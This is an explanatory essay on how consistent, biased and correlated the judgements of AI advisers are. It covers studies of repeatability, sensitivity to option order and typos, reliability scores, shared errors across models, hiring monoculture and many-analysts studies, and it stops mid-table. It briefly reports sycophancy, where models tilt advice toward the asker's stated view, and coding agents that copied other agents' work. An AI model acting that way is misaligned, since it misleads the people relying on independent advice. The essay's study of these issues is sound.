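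Newer models differ widely in how consistently they repeat their own answers. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (November 2026), three models each predicted ten times how 340 people had answered two survey questions. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, GPT-5.4-mini's runs scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or 0.98 on both. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (June 2026) repeated another judging task five times. The share of runs matching a model's usual judgement ranged from 0.83 for Mistral Large to 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 at 0.95, though each figure rests on fewer than 20 cases.

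Averages can hide this variation. In *ListQA* (October 2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B graded 9,045 answers from each of three other models five times, at a temperature of 0.7. Each model's average grade varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 10% to 14% of individual answers did not get the same grade all five times. This hardly matters for ranking AI models by their averages, but it matters more for a job applicant, who is graded only once.

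### Wording, order and stray text

Repeating an identical question doesn't show how much the answer depends on the wording. Yagubyan wrote two versions of the judging instructions with the same meaning and tried them on ten of the tasks. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 comparisons. So if every manager in a company phrases the question differently, some of the noise between managers will remain in the advice they get. A fixed template removes this noise, but any bias from its wording will affect every manager's advice, so it makes sense to try several wordings before choosing one.

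Rewording a question doesn't always change the meaning of the answer much. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), from November, the two models answered 15 questions about bird flu in five wordings, 30 times each, and their answers stayed close in meaning. But this is a lenient test for an adviser, because two long answers can be similar in meaning overall and still recommend different things.

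The order of the options strongly affects some models' choices. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges in March and April 2026, all at temperature zero, and showed them pairs of answers in both orders. A judge that ignored order would choose the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small open model Qwen 3 8B by 19.

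Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were also among the most repeatable judges, each with a retest score of at least 0.95. A company that tested them only by repeating the same question would have found almost nothing wrong. To catch verdicts that depend on the order of the options, it would have to present each pair in both orders and treat the result as undecided if the verdict changes.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026) ran a similar check on legal questions in *Generative Gap Filling*. They described disputes over recently filed commercial contracts to several models, asking once whether one party should win and, in a separate session, whether the other should. The two answers were compatible about 85% of the time and contradictory the rest. A lawyer who asked only whether their client should win would not have noticed the contradictions.

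Typing errors and informal spellings can also change a model's verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether each of 3,822 short texts supported a stereotyped conclusion. They then introduced typing errors, used informal spellings or removed punctuation, without changing the meaning. With a realistic number of these changes, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on about 2% of texts, while the older and much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on between 4% and 12%. The 2% may include some run-to-run variation, since only the three open models ran with sampling switched off.

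These changes did not cancel out. In the most extreme comparison, untidy text turned neutral verdicts into findings of bias 120 times as often as the reverse. An adviser with this fault would systematically treat people who write informally differently from others. Correcting the spelling before the text reaches the model should help, and an organisation can check by submitting tidy and untidy versions of the same cases.

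Irrelevant information is a separate problem. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of people with conditions such as autism to 35 physicians and psychologists and to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some descriptions came with a photograph of the person looking neutral or happy, and others with a photograph of the person looking distressed. Which photograph they saw made no significant difference to the experts or the models. The study was small and the photographs may have been too subtle, so this is weak evidence that irrelevant information doesn't affect models, and it is safer to remove such information from the file.

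### Updates and agreeable answers

An adviser can also change because its provider has updated it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (October 2026) used 30 engineering problems, each with a flaw that would lead a careful engineer to reject it. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28, then 27 in a later run.

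People outside Anthropic can't tell from these numbers whether the company had changed Opus 5 in the meantime or whether the model varies more than three runs revealed. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because Opus 5 solved each of 25 ordinary problems in the same study at least once in three runs, as did the newer Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence about a system may no longer apply when its model, instructions or tools change, and that the affected parts then need retesting. A lender could keep 100 old applications and rerun them after every change. It could also ask its provider for a fixed version of the model, so that the model changes only when the lender chooses.

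Language models also tend to agree with the person asking. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that support their own view. Testers can measure this tendency by submitting each case with and without a sentence such as "I'm inclined to refuse this one" and counting how often the recommendation changes. If it often does, two loan officers with opposite hunches may each get advice that supports their own hunch, and the adviser won't have reduced the noise between them. The officers can reduce the problem by keeping their views out of the question or by asking for the arguments on both sides.

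### Scores for reliability

In work that first appeared in February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues turned these tests into a set of scores for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web browsers and databases. They borrow from fields like aviation and nuclear power, where engineers ask how a system fails as well as how often. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

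| Score | What the testers do | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Run each task five times | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes on a task |
| Trajectory consistency | Compare the agent's actions in each pair of runs | 1 minus the average difference, once for the mix of actions and once for their order |
| Resource consistency | Record costs, time and similar quantities | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean |
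| Fault robustness | Make tools fail with a probability of 20% | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Environment robustness | Change data formats and names | The same ratio, with the changed formats |
| Prompt robustness | Reword each instruction five ways | The same ratio, with the reworded instructions |
| Calibration | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate |
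| Discrimination | Use the same confidence ratings | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Brier score | Use the same confidence ratings | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0 |

The formula for outcome consistency comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, which is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in 9 out of 10 runs scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and one that succeeds in 5 out of 10 scores 0.

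An agent that succeeds in 1 run out of 10 also scores 0.64, because the formula measures consistency, not accuracy. Five runs is also a small sample, so an agent with a true success rate of one half will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck. Over many tasks, its score would average 0.2 instead of 0.

The robustness scores compare overall accuracy, so they can miss changes in individual cases. If rewording the instructions makes ten right answers wrong and corrects ten wrong ones, prompt robustness is still 1, although 20 customers would have received different advice. An organisation that cares about noise should also count the individual answers that change.

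Calibration and discrimination measure whether a user can tell when to trust the agent. Suppose an agent is right on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a manager find the 20% of answers that need checking. That requires discrimination, meaning that the agent is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. The Brier score rewards both.

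Rabanser and colleagues average the three consistency scores, do the same for robustness, and use the Brier score alone for predictability. The overall score is the average of those three results. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

They applied the scores to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked on 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 customer service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks.

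Every model had low outcome consistency, meaning that agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. Rewording the instructions hurt many models more than broken tools did. Calibration had improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved in customer service but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

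Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of attempting a task. The scoring formula may also contribute, since a small model that fails a difficult task every time gets the maximum score for consistency.

These results probably overstate the inconsistency of an adviser that answers one question at a time, because they come from agents, which can go wrong at any of several steps. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that a person who reviews the output provides some protection. They think an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but could be unacceptable if it acts alone.

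### The same verdict for different reasons

An adviser can give the same recommendation every time and still explain it differently. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek model check whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements had followed instructions. Each model checked every text 90 times at a temperature of zero.

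The yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. The reasons were much less stable when a model had to count. In checks on whether a review stayed within 200 words, the most common word count appeared in only 19% of runs on average. One run might give 185 words and another 192, with a verdict of "yes" both times.

When the models had to find specific items in a text, such as examples of projects, their reasons matched in more than 90% of runs. When they judged tone and style, their reasons matched in 35% to 83% of runs. The method probably exaggerates the inconsistency, because it counts some differences in phrasing as different reasons.

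These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may count better. But an employee who challenges a performance review will want to know the reason for it, and a company that has checked only the verdicts can't be sure the reason would be the same if the review were run again. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary software for anything it can verify, such as a word count.

### People and models on the same contracts

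The 86% measures how often one model agreed with itself. Yagubyan compares it with earlier findings that people choosing between AI answers agreed with one another 66% or 81% of the time, but those figures measure agreement between different people, judging other texts. Agreement between different models is a closer comparison, and the usual verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini matched on only 76% of tasks (kappa 0.51). That result covers just two models from one company.

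Arbel and Hoffman provide a fairer comparison because people and models did the same task. They took three real contracts, hid an agreed clause in each, and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. Readers had to choose the right outcome from four options. The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right 88% of the time.

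The models' answers also varied less than the people's. If the accuracy figures were success rates on a single question, two answers from the models would match roughly 78% of the time. Two lawyers' answers would match roughly 40% to 52% of the time, depending on which wrong answers they chose. Part of the gap may be due to the lawyers making less effort, since people find it tedious to read a long contract for an online survey.

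One of the contracts involved a bottle manufacturer whose customer had refused to take an order. In 84 runs the models correctly concluded that the customer had to pay, and they then had to answer a follow-up question about the price. All 84 answers were wrong, and 81 of them were identical. People did much better on the follow-up question.

### Consistent and wrong

A model's agreement with itself is therefore weak evidence that it is right. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, give each of 300 answers a mark out of 100 on three separate runs. LLaMA gave the same mark all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen for 92%. But their marks correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively, with the average marks of nine people, who agreed closely with one another. LLaMA's marks were also 23 points too high on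 average.

Those are old models, and they were marking the output of an even older one, so this is an extreme case. Norman and colleagues found a milder version in much newer judges. When predicting which of two answers human experts had preferred, all 21 models had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, so not every disagreement is a mistake. When one answer was objectively better, kappa varied far more, from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, and a buyer could not have learned of these differences from the models' repeatability.

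A model can also reproduce people's inconsistency. The descriptions that Wodziński and colleagues used imitate the files of Polish disability boards, which decide whether somebody needs constant or long-term care. Each expert and each model rated how well the person described functioned and then assessed whether that person qualified for support. Neither the experts' ratings nor the models' were significantly related to their decisions about support, although one would expect lower ratings to go with more support.

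With so few experts and models, the study could easily have missed a real relationship, so the result doesn't establish that the decisions were arbitrary. The difference between the professions is more informative. Physicians and psychologists gave similar ratings of functioning, but psychologists granted support in an average of 5.4 cases, compared with 3.7 for physicians and 3.6 for the models.

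The interviews suggest this is because most physicians took a person's "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists also included communication and social contact. Most of the models defined the term as most physicians did. A board that used one of these models as a second opinion might make more uniform decisions, but it would be adopting the physicians' definition without having discussed the disagreement.

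### Whether AI errors are harder to foresee

Some critics accept that AI systems may make fewer errors than people but argue that the errors differ in kind. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, attribute this difference to how the systems learn. A model learns which answers are statistically plausible given its training data, and a plausible answer can be false.

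Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a question about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because the boy is his son. The question states that the surgeon is the boy's father, but a reasoning model answered that the surgeon was the mother. Its training data contained many copies of a well-known riddle with that answer. No attentive person would make this mistake. Stadelmann and colleagues conclude that such errors look nonsensical to people but are predictable to anyone who understands how models work.

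This is more true of the type of error than of the individual case. Somebody who knows about the riddle can predict that models may give wrong answers to altered versions of familiar questions. It is harder to predict which of next week's insurance claims will resemble a familiar case closely enough to cause an error. The agent's confidence should help identify those claims, but discrimination scores on general tasks indicate that it has not become a much better guide.

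People are also likely to look for errors in the wrong places. A supervisor knows that a new employee will struggle with difficult files and that a tired one will be careless in the afternoon, but neither rule applies to a language model. Shergadwala observes that people assume a model that can write a sonnet can also count words, as a person could.

Testing can replace some of this missing intuition. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (July 2026) gave models the same project management exam five times and found that total scores varied by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Because so little of the variation was random, the models' weaknesses formed visible patterns, such as misreading restrictive wording or failing on particular question formats. An organisation that finds such patterns can send the affected cases to a person.

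Arbel and Hoffman found a similar pattern when they repeated their experiment with 119 recent contracts, hiding a single clause in each. The six models were right 87% of the time, and 15 contracts accounted for about three quarters of the errors. The models were right 94% of the time when the clause followed the usual practice in the market or the law, but only 60% of the time when it didn't. Another model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so the exact figures for the two groups are uncertain.

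Lawyers made this error too. In the bottle dispute, most of the lawyers who answered wrongly picked the outcome that standard commercial practice would suggest, and lawyers as a group did worse than members of the public. A firm could therefore expect its AI adviser to be weakest on unusual contracts, but it shouldn't assume that an experienced lawyer will catch the mistake.

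## Pooling several opinions, and the errors they share

An organisation that doubts a single opinion can average several, whether from people or models. Averaging reduces noise because one judge's high estimate tends to cancel another's low one. It does little to reduce shared errors, the mistakes that several judges make on the same cases.

### What averaging removes

Suppose k underwriters price the same policies. Each underwriter's errors have a variance of σ², and the errors of any two underwriters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², divided by k²:

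variance of the average = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/k, so averaging four underwriters' estimates halves the typical error. If ρ is 0.5, averaging four reduces it by only 21%. The variance never falls below ρσ², however many underwriters the company asks. A constant bias, such as pricing every policy 10% too low, isn't included in this formula, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

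The effective number of votes is the number of independent opinions that would give the same variance:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Four underwriters whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are worth 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent votes. Even a thousand would be worth slightly less than 2, because the limit is 1/ρ.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve evaluators with such similar training that their lasting biases correlate at 0.9. Pooling their opinions removes bias only about as well as pooling 1.1 independent evaluators would. It reduces their occasion noise, which they don't share, to 29% of one evaluator's. The panel is therefore much more consistent than one evaluator but almost as biased.

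Small panels can also leave a lot of noise. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which averaged their reviewers' scores. According to Arbuzov, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021).

### Nine models, two votes

Asking one model several times mostly removes its occasion noise. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. When a model voted three times on the same items, its errors were nearly identical each time, so taking the majority vote hardly helped. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was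 right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%.

Models from different companies are more independent, but not by as much as one might hope. In May 2026, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives

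9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had the same individual error rates but their errors were independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it appears.

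Adding more models of this kind would not have helped much, since five already gave the equivalent of 1.96 independent votes and the limit is 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem either, as Claude and Gemini made the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Having the models reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

One objection is that many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. If the models agreed on a defensible reading that most people had not chosen, Kohli's method would count that as a shared error. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

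These models are no longer the newest, but better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

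Errors are even more highly correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasts. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

### Panels of people and AI

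Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The estimate is rough because it treats the labellers as interchangeable, but it suggests that people share fewer of their errors with one another than models do. People also make different mistakes from models.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, studied 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made of 2,133 written cases on an online platform. They gave the same cases to five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and combined the answers by computer. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. The computer weighted these points according to each source's accuracy on other cases.

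The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians. Yet adding even one physician to a model improved the result, and groups that mixed several physicians with AI were the most accurate. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. When both were wrong, two models were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than a physician and a model were. In mixed groups, the correct diagnosis therefore accumulated points, while the remaining points were spread across different wrong diagnoses.

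Wrong answers can scatter like this only when a question has many possible answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary of the research, says that the advantage holds particularly for open-ended questions. If a loan officer and a model are both wrong about whether to approve or refuse a loan, they must have given the same wrong answer.

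The platform's editors may have chosen cases partly for their educational value, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound for ordinary practice. Newer models also miss fewer diagnoses, which may leave physicians less to add. The physicians in the study had not seen the models' answers. If they had, some might have dropped a diagnosis that would have corrected the model's error.

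Zöller and colleagues suggest a version that saves time, in which a hospital asks a second physician only when the first disagrees with the models. But then nobody checks the cases in which the first physician and the models make the same mistake.

### The jury theorem

The usual argument for large panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. In 1785 he showed that when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and the voters are independent and each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With three independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With nine advisers it is right in 98%. If each adviser is usually wrong, adding more makes the majority less accurate.

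This argument fails when the models share errors. Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between open models from different developers, on a measure that gives higher values than Kohli's. In the simplest version of their theory, if each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority would be wrong in 14% of cases even with an unlimited number of models.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, September 2026) examines what the theorem implies for a user who sees the advisers' votes but doesn't know the right answer. Adding independent advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes disagreement more common. Sasahara and colleagues call a split with at least two advisers on each side "visible dissent". With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more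 than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees visible dissent in 61% of cases.

The balance between the two depends on whether each adviser's accuracy, p, is above or below 80%. In a large panel of K advisers, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ᴷ, and the chance of near-unanimity roughly like pᴷ. These rates are equal when 4(1 − p) = p, or p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens with 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time, and with 6 if each is right 60%.

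A panel can split without having failed, but users are right to trust a narrow majority less. Suppose 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time divide 8 to 6. Six votes on each side cancel, and the remaining two give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, that the majority is right. That is a probability of 84.5%, compared with 93.8% before anyone counted the votes.

Shared errors usually reduce the disagreement a user sees, because the advisers make the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing the number of splits with the number that independent advisers of the same accuracy would produce. A shortfall suggests shared error, unless easy questions or differences in accuracy explain it. They ran no experiments with people, so how users react to larger panels remains untested.

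### Approval chains

Many organisations combine opinions through a series of approvals rather than a vote. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared a hierarchy, where every level must approve a project, with what they called a polyarchy, where any one reviewer can approve it. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the structure determines which of these errors become the organisation's decisions.

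Suppose two reviewers each make the wrong decision on 20% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same project 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and at least one is wrong 36% of the time. A hierarchy, where both reviewers must approve a project, therefore accepts 4% of bad projects and rejects 36% of good ones. A polyarchy, where one approval is enough, accepts 36% of bad projects and rejects 4% of good ones.

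If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The table includes the correlation of 0.391 from Kohli's panel as an intermediate case. In the last row, both reviewers always follow the same AI adviser, which is wrong 20% of the time.

| Arrangement | Good projects rejected | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 36% | 4% |
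| Either may approve, independent errors | 4% | 36% |
| Both must approve, correlation 0.391 | 30% | 10% |
| Either may approve, correlation 0.391 | 10% | 30% |
| Either arrangement, both follow the same adviser | 20% | 20% |

If half of the projects are good, the second reviewer doesn't reduce the total number of errors here, but does let the organisation make fewer of the more harmful kind. A bank that requires two signatures to stop bad loans accepts that it will lose some good customers. If both signatories follow one adviser, bad approvals rise from 4% to 20% and the bank loses fewer good customers, which is the same result it would get with one signature.

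Li and Hai prove more generally that as the correlation approaches 1, every voting rule for a committee of fixed size gives the same result as a single reviewer. They also tested choosing the number of required approvals according to how harmful each type of error is. This reduced the average loss from 60.25 under simple majorities to 52.50, and also accounting for the correlations reduced it to 50.77. A company should therefore decide which mistake is worse before putting much effort into measuring correlations.

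Other arrangements lie between the two extremes. If two out of three independent reviewers must approve, both error rates fall to 10.4%. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that such arrangements achieve trade-offs that neither extreme can, but require consulting more people.

People who share an AI adviser don't always make more similar mistakes, because they don't follow all of its advice. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help during diagnosis were more accurate than those without it, and their remaining errors were more varied. Combining their diagnoses by majority vote also helped more. An organisation can check whether sharing an adviser makes its reviewers' errors more or less alike by recording each reviewer's decision separately and counting how often they are wrong on the same case.

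### Many firms, one adviser

For a job applicant, a market with many employers works like a polyarchy, because one offer is enough. If three employers would each wrongly reject an applicant 20% of the time, independently of one another, all three do so only 0.8% of the time. If they all follow the same adviser, and it has the same 20% error rate, the noise between employers disappears but all three wrongly reject the applicant 20% of the time.

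Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also harm the employers, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than their own staff. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, even if the algorithm misranked that candidate. If they use their own staff, the second firm assesses the remaining candidates afresh.

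For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm, and the rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings. Suppose also that the firms' own staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But the combined value of the two hires averages 2.47 when both firms use it and 2.48 when neither does.

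The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is slightly better still. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. This conclusion does not cover the harm to particular applicants.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses data on about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models used the results to recommend or reject them. The vendor kept the results for 330 days, so applicants could not start afresh with each employer. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. At the vendor's average rejection rate of 42%, independent decisions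 would have rejected about 3% for all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, which is also more than independent decisions would have.

Bommasani and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The rejections fitted what independent decisions would produce, but the researchers had made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weak ones would often be rejected everywhere even if each employer judged them separately. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't tell how much of the excess comes from repeated mistakes.

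The researchers also had the vendor run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But applicants would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

### Second chances

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against some of its critics. They argue that a shared hiring algorithm doesn't leave more people without jobs. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten miss out either way, since the runner-up at one firm can be the first choice at the next. Using many algorithms changes which ten miss out, so an applicant who gets a job on a second chance displaces someone who would otherwise have been hired.

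This argument is convincing when the number of places is fixed. It applies less well to lending, where a bank can usually lend to everyone above its threshold. If several banks reject the same sound borrower because of one adviser's mistake, no other borrower necessarily gains. Hedden and Raghavan accept that people are more likely to succeed under varied algorithms if every firm hires whoever passes a fixed score, but object that this assumes more jobs. A different objection to second chances applies in lending, where independent banks also give bad borrowers more chances to be approved by mistake.

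The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the hiring study, proposes that each firm add some randomness to its screening, so that fewer people are rejected everywhere before a human reads their application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that reaching a human reader often does little for someone who doesn't get the job. They add that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and correct, because each outcome follows directly from one ranking.

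### Exploration

Hedden and Raghavan think the stronger argument against monoculture is about information. A single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates, so employers learn little about unfamiliar ones who might have done well. With varied algorithms, employers try out more kinds of people, and the algorithms together contain more information than any one of them. A vendor could combine them into one larger algorithm that does at least as well, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

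Ordinary noise is a poor way to explore because nobody compares the results. An employer would learn more by reserving a few places for candidates the adviser is uncertain about and recording how they perform.

*Randomisation as a tool for organisational decision-making* (Dushnitsky, Eggers and colleagues, 2023) describes a strategy called "spray and pray", in which a fund deliberately explores by investing at random in many young companies that meet minimum criteria, then gives more money to those that do well. The strategy suits venture capital because one great success can pay for many failures. It would be harder for a lender to copy, because the most a loan can return is repayment with interest.

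### Deliberate lotteries

Several research funders also leave part of the choice to chance. At the British Academy, experts decide only which proposals deserve funding, and the academy draws lots among those if it can't fund them all. The Swiss National Science Foundation has experts rank the proposals and draws lots only for those near the funding line. Dushnitsky and colleagues explain that reviewers can recognise very good and mediocre proposals but are much worse at ranking the ones in between.

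A lottery can give two equally good proposals different answers, which is the kind of inconsistency a noise audit is meant to expose. But the funder chooses where chance applies and gives everyone in the draw the same odds. Chance also decides when reviewers rank proposals that they can't really tell apart, but then the odds are unknown and depend on who reviewed each proposal.

The main objection to a draw is that it ignores whatever the reviewers know. If their scores near the funding line predict success even slightly, following them will fund better research on average than drawing lots. A funder can test this by giving money to some proposals just below the line and comparing their results with the results of proposals just above it. If there is no difference, a draw would fund equally good research and save the experts the work of ranking.

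## Data analysis by human teams and by AI agents

Data analysis is subject to noise, as interviews and insurance quotes are, even though a computer does the arithmetic. The analyst first has to decide which records to leave out, how to define the outcome, what else to adjust for and which statistical model to use. Two competent analysts can make different choices and get different answers from the same data.

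Researchers measure this with many-analysts studies, in which several teams independently test the same hypothesis on the same dataset. These studies are designed like a noise audit, with a dataset in place of the insurance applications.

### Human teams

In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of this, meaning a difference that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026). A client who hired one of these teams at random would have had a 31% chance of getting the less common answer.

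In 2022, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues report in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) that only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Gao and Xiao note in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026) that the teams' known characteristics explained just 4% of the variation in results.

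In the largest study, published in 2024, 164 finance teams analysed the records of 720 million trades in futures on a European share index. They tested six hypotheses, such as whether the market's efficiency had changed. Analysts report the uncertainty that comes from having limited data as a standard error. The teams' estimates also differed from one another, and the middle half of them covered a range about as wide as the standard error of a single estimate. Each team's report therefore left out an uncertainty roughly as large as the one it stated.

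The teams disagreed more on some questions than on others. *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) reports that when the teams estimated how the share of trading done for clients had changed, half of their answers lay between −3.5% and −2.4% a year. For market efficiency, half lay between −6.2% and +0.5%. The data showed directly which trades were for clients, but the teams had to choose their own measure of efficiency.

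### 150 AI agents

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) apply the same design to AI. They ran 150 copies of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, 100 with the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6. Every agent received the same instructions and ten years of trading data on SPY, a fund that tracks a US share index. Each estimated how much six market features had changed per year. Gao and Xiao kept the agents apart because in trial runs some had found and copied other agents' work.

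In the table, the spread is the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points a year. The last column shows what share of the variation between agents the most influential single choice explains.

| Yearly change in | Median estimate | Spread | Most influential choice | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
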